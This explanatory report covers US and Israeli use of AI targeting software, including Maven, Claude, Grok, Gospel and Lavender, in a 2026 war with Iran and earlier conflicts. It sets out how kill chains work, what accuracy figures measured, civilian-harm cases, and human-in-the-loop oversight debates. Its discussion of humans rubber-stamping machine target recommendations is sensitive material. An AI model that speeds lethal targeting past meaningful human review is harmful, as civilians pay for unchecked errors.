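# Public concern over US and Israeli use of AI in the 2026 Iran war

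## How air strikes are planned and where AI enters

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and both used artificial intelligence to help find and rank targets and plan strikes. This became publicly controversial after an American missile strike destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab on the first day. Critics have since questioned how accurate the software is, whether officers who approve strikes so quickly exercise real judgement, and who is accountable for the deaths. Much of this debate depends on how a modern military chooses targets, because AI is used at many stages of that process and at most of them does not fire weapons.

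### From a database entry to a strike

Planners use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. They can complete these steps in minutes for a missile launcher on a truck. They usually work more slowly and document more when the target is a fixed site, such as a warehouse on the edge of a naval base that holds or once held missiles.

The warehouse starts as an entry in the target database, the official intelligence record of sites and their functions. The entry gives the building's coordinates, its category of use and some indication of when an analyst last reviewed it. Software helps mainly by handling volume: image-recognition models can check far more satellite and drone pictures than any staff could, marking vehicles or new walls, and fusion software can combine those detections with intercepted signals and older reports on a single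 map. Even a correct detection of a long flat roof does not establish whether the building holds missiles or desks, so an analyst is supposed to infer its use and revisit that judgment when the site changes.

Someone then has to nominate the warehouse by arguing that destroying it would serve one of the commander's objectives. A program can search the database for every site of the same type, rank the results, summarise the reporting on each and draft the target folder, the file that accompanies the target from then on. A person is still supposed to supply the reason for striking this particular site in this war.

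Vetting tests the intelligence in the folder. Analysts, ideally not the ones who made the nomination, check whether the evidence shows a missile store and how old that evidence is. Software can flag a photograph that is years out of date or a report that contradicts the others. It can also make vetting worse if it rewords the same outdated entry that the nomination relied on, because the two documents then seem to confirm each other when both rest on one source.

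Staff also compare the site with the no-strike list, a register of hospitals, schools, places of worship and other protected places. A computer does this instantly, but it misses any protected place that nobody has entered on the list, such as a clinic next door to the target.

Then planners choose the weapon, the aim point and the hour. Long before the current wave of AI, computers did many of the calculations, combining models of blast and fragmentation with population estimates to forecast civilian casualties. Newer software can match weapons to targets and draft the whole plan. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on a tool built from AI agents, which are programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. The planners' job is to check the assumptions, above all how many people are likely to be in nearby buildings,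 and to choose a smaller bomb or a different hour if that would spare them.

A military lawyer reviews the result. A language model can summarise the folder or find the relevant rule, but the lawyer has to judge whether the warehouse is a lawful target and whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable. The lawyer then advises a commander, who makes the decision. In American practice, a strike with a higher forecast of civilian deaths generally needs a decision from a more senior commander. By this stage, software can present a ranked queue of targets with links to the supporting evidence, and much of the later dispute is about whether anyone had time to look at that evidence.

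Some strikes offer a last chance to notice a mistake. A pilot with a camera can see children in a yard and break off the attack. A ship's crew launching a cruise missile at fixed coordinates hundreds of kilometres away usually cannot see the target, so they would not notice an error in the target folder. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage. Image software can compare pictures from before and after the strike, but overhead pictures rarely show who died inside a building. People are supposed to investigate reports of civilian deaths and correct the database.

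AI shortens the finding, sorting and drafting far more than the checking. A headquarters that produces folders ten times faster with the same number of analysts and lawyers must either let a queue build up or give each folder less attention. People are also prone to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. Witnesses warned Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control when the software also shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

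### The law the reviewers apply

The lawyer's tests come from international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. Its most complete written rules on attacks are in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but states generally accept the core of those rules as customary law that binds everyone.

*Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. A building becomes a military objective when its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A record of the building's past use is therefore not enough to establish that it is a military objective.

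*Proportionality* forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule concerns what the commander could reasonably foresee, not the actual toll. There is no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

The duty to take *precautions* requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and reduce civilian harm, before and during an attack. They must call off a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Software can make it feasible to run checks that staff could not do by hand, but it can also speed up targeting so much that nobody does them.

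### Decision support and autonomous weapons

All the software in the warehouse example, up to the commander's approval, is decision support. It gathers data and recommends targets, weapons or plans, which a person then approves or rejects. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and US forces used in Iran, is a decision-support system. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Israeli Harpy drone as an early example because it could detect and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s.

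Public debate often confuses autonomous weapons with AI that helps people identify targets. A quarrel between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic early in 2026 added to the confusion. Anthropic refused to allow the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that the Pentagon was not publicly known to have put Claude, or any comparable model, in such a weapon. The reported use in Iran was to help people identify likely targets, which even a strict ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented.

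The border can be unclear. Pentagon policy classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for the individual tanks, it is hard to say whether a person or the software chose what they hit.

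*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, goes further and argues that the software of an AI-enabled kill chain should count as a weapon system. The proposal's main attraction is that it would bring targeting software under rules written for weapons. But the category would include both a missile that selects its own target and a recommendation that an analyst, a lawyer and a commander were each free to reject. When such a recommendation leads to a disaster, investigators need to know which of those people failed to reject it and why.

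### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human involvement come from control engineering. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, the machine acts with no human input after activation. The same hardware can be used in more than one of these ways. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone that its maker, Anduril, markets with an operator "on the loop" because it can fly a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each attack, which puts that person in the loop.

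Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop the "loop" vocabulary altogether. His first objection, in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), is that whether someone is in the loop depends on which process the loop is drawn around. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on it if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Similarly, the commander is firmly in the loop if the process is the strike on the warehouse, but if it is the ranking that put the warehouse near the top of the queue and left other sites off, perhaps nobody approved anything.

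His other main objection, which matters more for Iran, is that the phrase sets no standard for the quality of human involvement. An officer who accepts a folder after three seconds is "in the loop" just as much as one who studies it for an hour.

The proposed remedy is meaningful human control, which requires that people have the time, information and authority to make a real decision about using force. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt this standard for developing and selecting targets as well as for the attack, and argues that American practice already follows it, though disjointedly. Just Security finds the term as ambiguous as rival terms, and there is no agreed test for how much time or information is enough. It still seems the better starting point, because it focuses on whether the person could have said no, and on what grounds.

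### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American rule that comes up most often in this debate is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify the appropriate level. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level varies with the weapon and the setting.

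The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also lists the directive's more concrete requirements, including realistic testing against an enemy who adapts and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must also review and approve a proposed autonomous weapon unless it is exempt. The directive applies only to the Pentagon, so it does not bind the CIA, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.

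The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that, contrary to news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also does not require a human in the loop, although a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cited it for the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, observed that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The official may have been describing what the military does rather than what the directive requires.

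The larger limit for the Iran war is that Directive 3000.09 governs weapons, not decision support. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) counts certain "fire and forget" guided missiles as semi-autonomous because a person has identified the target. The directive does not cover how that person identified it or how much of the work a program did. DiNapoli calls this a regulatory gap. The law of war and the rules of engagement apply whatever tools a staff uses, but there is no equivalent of the directive's weapon reviews for a targeting program before its first use in war.

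President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required a review every year afterwards. The memorandum also ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems, which could cover decision support. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite, including compressed testing and any loss of commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to be public. The 2023 version is therefore the last known one, though the Pentagon may have finished an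 unpublished update.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report on internal papers. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), an account of leaked Pentagon papers, adds that people initiate actions under the present rules, but that the doctrine foresees a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so its account should be treated with caution.

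### The war in outline

The war began on the morning of 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes from the air and the sea. US Central Command (CENTCOM), under Admiral Brad Cooper, ran the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury. Israel called its campaign Operation Roaring Lion. The opening attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and within hours Iran was firing ballistic missiles at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces. By 21 June Vice President JD Vance was meeting Iranian, Pakistani and Qatari representatives in Switzerland. It is uncertain how much those talks had settled by December 2026.

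## The record before the war, 2017 to February 2026

When the bombing of Iran began, the American military had been using AI to look for targets for about eight years, and Israel had used it throughout its war in Gaza. Critics therefore had a record to draw on, but it was patchy. The Pentagon has exempted Project Maven, its best-known AI programme, from freedom-of-information requests for years, and it keeps the budget secret. Much of the American history comes from one journalist, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, whose book on the programme came out in the spring of 2026. Kraus's (2026) review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, praises its neutrality but raises the possibility that Manson's sources sometimes gave her a curated view.

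### From drone video to a targeting platform

Project Maven began because American drones filmed far more video than analysts could watch. The book interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) mentions five people who stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, proposed using computer vision, software that picks out and labels objects in images, for part of the work. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 for a demonstration in which a white dot appeared whenever a certain object came into view. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017. The first team had six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

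Work wanted AI in the field by the end of that year, and the team sent algorithms to Somalia. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would cause little fuss. The software judged each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and it marked everything in view. The operators soon disconnected it. They started using it again after a Maven contractor came to work with them. During one live raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen, which won over some of the programme's own doubters. Even so, Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

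Google supplied some of the early algorithms, and Cukor hoped the company would build a kind of Google Earth for war, a map on which an officer could click on a detected object to get its coordinates. In 2018 Google employees protested against the work, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Cukor then turned to Palantir, a data company whose software he had used in Afghanistan. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes Project Maven, the whole programme, including the models that recognise objects, from the Maven Smart System, the platform on which officers see the models' detections beside other data and act on them.

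In Maven's early years, officials said publicly that it had nothing to do with targeting. But Manson told Hendrix that, according to her reporting, the intention to use it for targeting was there from the start. This gave critics some reason to distrust official descriptions of the software later.

The platform's first big test was Ukraine in 2022, where the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to find Russian equipment. The models did badly at first because nobody had trained them for snow or for Ukraine. Contractors had to retrain them overnight on new satellite pictures of the tank columns outside Kyiv. By May the corps was regularly passing the Ukrainians "points of interest", a term it chose to avoid saying that Americans were picking targets. It passed 70 on some days and 267 on one day.

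By 2024, CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources. In Pentagon demonstrations described by CSIS, a user selects an object that the software has detected, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack, all on one screen. Staff had previously moved the same information by hand between eight or nine systems. From November 2024, Palantir also offered Anthropic's language model Claude on classified networks. According to figures from Manson reported by GZERO Media (2026), the platform could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards.

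The most quoted evidence of the platform's productivity comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that a cell of roughly 20 people matched the output of the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion, which had more than 2,000. This compares an exercise with a war, and only on output. CSIS also maintains that the platform can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its evidence covers only speed and staffing. A cell could work as fast as the 2003 one with far fewer people and still make more mistakes.

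The Army wanted to go even faster. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image recognition, said the Army wanted a unit to make 1,000 good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets, according to Breaking Defense (2025). This was a goal, though some later accounts present it as something the software already does, and it shows what pace the Army considered reasonable. If 20 people shared the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

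Manson told Hendrix that the platform's developers counted six points in their decision cycle at which a person was involved. According to her reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers were taking over at three of those points, and the person was becoming a supervisor at one. A commander still made the final decision to strike. One officer told her he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

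Supporters replied that people also kill the wrong people without such software. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and Maven played no part in it. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Nobody can test that claim, but software can save a life by noticing a child whom a tired analyst has missed. Kraus accepts this but still finds the net effect unclear, because easier targeting may also lead commanders to strike more often.

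### What the accuracy figures measured

The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy are Pentagon numbers that Bloomberg published in 2024. Air Force Times cited them in March 2026, reporting that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the original report, says that the 60% came from tests and that the analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps. A news report on Nordot adds that the object was a tank and the bad conditions were snow. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths in war, instead attributes the drop to the changeable desert of western Iraq. Snow seems more likely, because the training pictures came mostly from deserts.

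These tests measured whether a model could name an object visible in a picture, not whether it could tell what a building was used for. A single percentage also doesn't distinguish between overlooking a tank, which wastes an opportunity, and labelling a lorry as a tank, which may put the driver on a target list. Analysts were supposed to check the detections, so the results don't imply that 40% of Maven's targets were false.

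Other published accuracy rates vary too much for any single one to deserve much weight. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a claim of about 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building after one week of the first combat trials, which is hard to reconcile with Manson's account of the same period. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting model, separate from Maven, was about 25% accurate in real conditions, though its confidence score was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, blamed the training data. This may be the most troubling of these results, because an officer who sees "90%" on the screen has little reason to look again.

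No newer official accuracy rate for Maven appears to be public. In May 2025 Whitworth said the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80%, according to Defense One (2025). He credited better models for part of the gain, but the figure does not measure their accuracy. The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* reports the same 80%, along with the remark that the best way to judge a year's progress is by how quickly the models run. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that NGA had also begun its first attempt to develop common criteria for judging the accuracy and reliability of such models, eight years after the programme began. The 2024 figures are out of date because engineers have kept working on the models since, and outsiders cannot tell how much better the models were by 2026.

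### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's air force ran short of targets in its Gaza wars of 2014 and 2021. The army had set up a targeting directorate in 2019 to solve that problem, and one of its tools was Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew). Gospel searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that resemble known enemy sites and recommends them as targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. The army has not disclosed exactly which data Gospel uses.

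Aviv Kochavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that in the war of May 2021 the new system produced 100 a day, half of which the military attacked. NPR reported a different count, in which Gospel produced about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war. The war lasted less than two weeks, so that is fewer than 20 a day, and Kochavi's figure may describe the best days or a broader category of target. Either way, the bottleneck had moved from finding targets to checking them, and by early November 2023 the directorate had identified more than 12,000 targets in the new war.

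The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington group sympathetic to Israel's military, found a flaw in Gospel's training data. The data included plenty of examples of targets but few of sites that analysts had examined and rejected, because the analysts had thrown that material away. A model needs both to learn to distinguish targets from other sites. One of the institute's officials hoped that the army had since corrected this.

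Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to the magazines *+972* and *Local Call*, which shared the testimony with *The Guardian*. The officers said the system processed large amounts of data to find men who resembled known members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, most of them junior, and at one stage listed 37,000. The army approved its wide use after a sample check found the list 90% accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the men did not belong on it.

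One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. In testimony quoted by Airwars, he felt he added nothing "as a human" beyond stamping the machine's choices. Officers also described a program called "Where's Daddy?", which tracked listed men until they went home, where the air force could bomb them most easily. Two said the military typically used unguided bombs against junior members, destroying whole houses. If a man was listed by mistake, the strike could kill a family with no connection to any armed group. Another source defended the method, saying that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior fighter and must accept some error.

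The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that the "system" in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. The officers' testimony contradicts the military on what the software was for. The two accounts conflict less directly on review time, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. Both could be true if the rules required independent verification and an officer spent only 20 seconds on it. The testimony is anonymous, and no outsider has been able to inspect the software, but six people gave it, and several of the details reflect badly on them.

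Israeli officials also said that software made the bombing more careful. A senior military source told *The Guardian* that an algorithm estimated how many civilians remained in a building before a strike and displayed the result as green, yellow or red. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 responded by pointing to the flattening of whole urban districts. The two claims can both be true, because accurate estimates of how many civilians are present do not protect them if commanders are willing to accept many civilian deaths.

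### The February 2024 strikes and the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, American bombers and fighters struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to an attack that killed three US service members in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, said that machine learning had helped narrow down the targets. Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* called her remarks the strongest confirmation so far that the American military used computer vision to find targets that it then hit. CENTCOM had tried the software in exercises for a year and moved it into operations after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

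Moore said that Maven helped to find possible targets but did not verify them or fire on them. She said that in exercises late in 2023, a program that proposed the order of attack and the best weapon "frequently fell short" of human planners. By 2026, according to CSIS, the platform included a similar function. Moore also said that a person checked every step and that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off", but experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that assurance.

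Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, died in Iraq that night. According to his brother Anmar, he was standing a few metres from a parked car when the strike hit it, and the family took two days to gather his remains. In a review released quietly in summer 2025, the Pentagon admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars identified him as al-Rawi and obtained a January 2025 letter of condolence to the family from the Air Force's chief of staff, who did not explain in it how al-Rawi had died. The family says it received no compensation from the United States.

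Airwars and *The Independent* asked whether AI had contributed to the error. A CENTCOM spokesperson first replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 Moore had described.

Both answers can be true only if the investigation had no way to detect AI. Airwars has read hundreds of the American military's civilian-casualty assessments and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. The lack of such a record is awkward for the software's supporters. One of their arguments, which Manson relayed to Hendrix, is that such platforms make decisions easier to trace because they tag every piece of data.

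Moore's statement makes some use of AI plausible, since she spoke of the strikes as a group, but "helped to narrow down" could mean anything from first detecting a site to rechecking one that analysts already knew. The case does not establish that an algorithm chose the car, or that a person working without one would have chosen differently. The investigation appeared only on 10 March 2026, ten days after the attack on Iran. When the war began, Moore's statement and the admission of one death were both public, but nobody had yet connected them.

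### The "AI-first" strategy of January 2026

Seven weeks before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to adopt AI much faster. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists three memoranda dated 9 January and a speech on 12 January. The main memorandum was a strategy in which the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, told every part of the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

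Hegseth set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each under a single leader who had to show progress every month. The one closest to targeting, Agent Network, was to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Swarm Forge was to find new ways of fighting with AI. Open Arsenal was to cut the time needed to turn technical intelligence into a new weapon from years to hours, and GenAI.mil was to give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models.

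The memo's general orders may matter more than the projects. Hegseth wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing, certification, and contracting and hiring rules among the possible "blockers" to remove. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, meeting monthly, that could waive any requirement Congress had not written into law. On its face, that authority covers the Pentagon's own directives, including 3000.09. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, the main demand in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

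The Department of War was to measure progress by speed of deployment, length of operational cycles, usage and "mission impact", and future funding would depend mainly on usage and impact. It also ordered a benchmark for the "objectivity" of models, meaning freedom from ideological tuning. The unclassified text sets no measure of how often a targeting model is wrong and does not mention harm to civilians.

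The sentence critics have quoted most often from Hegseth's directive is "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Jones and Kinsella (2026), in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, cite it alongside Gaza and the al-Rawi case, and argue that a military that puts speed before deliberation makes civilian deaths inevitable. The sentence covers all of the department's use of AI, including office work, and Hegseth did not tell anyone to skip the legal review of a strike. But he made no exception for targeting, where imperfect alignment is most dangerous.

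The seven projects had six months to produce a first demonstration. The war began well before that deadline, so most of the software American forces used against Iran must have predated the strategy.

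## What US and Israeli forces did with AI in Iran, from 28 February 2026

American commanders spoke openly about using AI in the war, but mostly in general terms. On 11 March, the twelfth day, Admiral Cooper said in a video that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data and make decisions faster than Iran could react. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* noted that he did not name any of the tools. He promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", what not to shoot and when. At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, he said that humans were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

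Most of the detail comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who described the software to a Palantir customer conference, to Congress and to a federal court, and from unnamed people familiar with it, who spoke to newspapers in the first week of the war. Stanley has an interest in the software's success, and nobody can question the unnamed sources. In March, Chatham House, a London research institute, judged in *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) that it was unclear exactly how, or how extensively, the United States was using Maven in Iran. Officials have since explained a good deal about how it was used, but much less about how extensively.

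### Maven in this campaign

At the Palantir conference on 12 March, Stanley gave the fullest public account of Maven's work. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combined information on Iranian positions from radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and other sources on one map. Engineers continued to add sources during the fighting. Stanley (2026) writes in *Written Statement for the Record*, prepared for a House subcommittee in May, that these included new sources of signals intelligence and commercial data, which CENTCOM received within 24 hours of asking.

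Machine-learning models then classify the objects in the incoming data and give each detection a confidence score, according to Vision of Humanity, a publication of the Institute for Economics and Peace. Once staff have formally identified a target, Maven proposes ways to strike it and ranks them. It searches for the best-placed unit and drafts a plan covering the direction of attack and the munitions. An officer reviews the proposal and either authorises the strike or passes the proposal up for approval.

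The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a report in *The Guardian* of two further functions. When the software recommends a weapon, it considers how many are left and how well that weapon has worked against similar targets. It also uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The legal function would be the more important of the two, because a military lawyer who receives a finished legal assessment with the target folder may check that assessment instead of making their own. No American official appears to have publicly confirmed this function.

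Stanley told the subcommittee that Maven and the War Data Platform, a companion system that supplies it with data, had "enabled U.S. forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets". That is the whole official count for the campaign's first 38 days, so he was crediting the software with a part in practically every American strike. But "enabled" could mean that the software spotted an unknown missile launcher under a bridge, or that an officer used its map to look up a naval base that analysts had kept on file for twenty years. The Pentagon has not said how many of the 13,000 targets were newly found, how many came from existing lists, or how many recommendations its officers rejected. Without those numbers, nobody can say how many targets AI "chose".

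### Claude, Grok and Lattice

The *Washington Post* reported in the first week of the war that Maven contained Anthropic's Claude and that the military was using the two for real-time targeting. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), The News International's reprint of that report, cites three people familiar with the system. Two of them said Claude had come into daily use across most of the military over the previous year and would stay in use until a replacement was ready, although the Pentagon had just banned it in a contract dispute. Reece (2026) quotes a passage on his blog in which two people said that Maven "powered by Claude" had suggested hundreds of targets, with precise coordinates and ranked by importance, while planners prepared for a possible war.

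Those sources were describing Maven and Claude together, but much of the later commentary has credited Claude alone. A language model is an unlikely source of precise coordinates, which Maven already had from its image-recognition models and the target database. Accounts of what Claude added are more modest and fairly consistent. Vision of Humanity says it turns intelligence reports into plain language for analysts and officers. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to make lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and to rank them. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. CSIS quotes Katrina Manson's book on the programme, in which Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, says language models can also find patterns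 over time in thousands of detections from the image software and help analysts work out what an enemy intends.

An image model can detect a truck parked at a certain spot, but it takes more to notice that the same kind of truck turns up near three tunnels on the nights before a missile launch. A language model might help most with finding such patterns, though mistakes there would also be the hardest to catch. An analyst can check a box drawn around a truck by looking at the picture, but has to go back through many reports to check a claimed pattern.

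Language models other than Claude may also have been involved. On 15 June the Justice Department filed a statement by Stanley in a lawsuit over a Mississippi power plant that supplies xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that American forces used xAI's model, Grok, to help deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in the first four days, and that Stanley called this a testament to the efficiency Grok had made possible. Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an agency report, instead says that Maven enabled the 2,000 strikes and that Grok is one of the models now inside Maven.

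The second version is easier to believe. xAI reached its agreement to put Grok on classified systems only around the start of the war. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor (Anthropic) and could not simply turn on other models. Stanley also had a reason to overstate Grok's part, because he made the statement to help the government argue that shutting the power plant would harm national security. He did not explain what operators had used Grok for. He did disclose that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, or up to six million pages of text, so by June the American military was using language models to read a great deal of material.

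Anduril, which makes the Altius drone, supplied another system, called Lattice. The Jerusalem Post describes it as a platform that combines live data from many different sensors, using computer vision, machine learning and a network in which devices pass data directly to each other. Maven's main users are staffs planning strikes, while Lattice works more directly with sensors and drones. CENTCOM had used Lattice before the war in an exercise on defending against drones, according to ExecutiveBiz's *CENTCOM Deploys Anduril's Lattice for Desert Guardian Exercise*. There is little evidence about its use in Iran. Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that Lattice integrated sensor data "to support situational awareness and autonomous operations", but gives no example. The Army awarded Anduril a contract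 worth up to $20 billion during the war, but an Army purchase is weak evidence of what CENTCOM was using.

### The military's case

The military mainly argues that AI saves time. In the video of 11 March Cooper said that AI tools can turn work that took hours, and sometimes days, into seconds. In May Stanley said that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting across CENTCOM's region had gone from weeks to hours. Neither man said which step took seconds. They were probably referring to searching and sorting data, which is believable but leaves unknown how long anyone spent on review. If a whole strike took seconds from detection to approval, no lawyer or analyst could have seriously reviewed it, and Cooper's promise about human decisions would mean little. Vision of Humanity wrote that Cooper's remark appeared to confirm that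 the Army had reached its goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Cooper gave no such number, and at that rate the forces would have got through the whole campaign's targets in 13 hours.

Speed mattered to commanders because Iran could move launchers, disperse its forces and repair bomb damage. Hitting sites faster than Iran could restore them was supposed to reduce the fire on Israel, the Gulf states and American troops. On 10 March General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% since the start of the war and ballistic missile attacks by 90%. The bombing presumably caused much of that decline, but it is unclear how much AI contributed to the bombing's effect, since the United States and Israel also controlled the air and had prepared for months.

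Officials also argue that the software lets a headquarters do more without adding staff. In Iraq and Afghanistan, Stanley told Congress, "scaling operations meant scaling people". He said Maven had more than 50,000 users, from operators near the front to the president, all working from the same picture. Disconnected systems cause mistakes in war, so a shared picture may improve safety, but it also means that one wrong entry reaches every user at once.

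The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from using AI to warn aircrews of danger, rather than to choose targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators on 12 May that on the first day his staff realised Reaper drones and other aircraft were flying into danger that national intelligence agencies could see but the crews could not. The warnings were top secret, and staff needed 20 to 30 minutes to produce a version they could send to a cockpit or a drone operator's station. Air Force Times' *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026) reports that a small team built AI "bots" that did this in two to three seconds. Conley said the command had data indicating that the tool had saved "a lot of aircraft" over 60 days.

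He did not publish the data, and losses were still considerable. By mid-May Iranian fire had brought down two crewed American aircraft over Iran and reportedly destroyed some 24 Reapers. But the mechanism is plausible, because a warning that arrives 20 minutes late is useless to a crew that has already flown past the missile battery. Mistaken warnings also usually do less harm than mistakes in targeting, which can kill a family, because a false warning tends only to send an aircraft on a detour.

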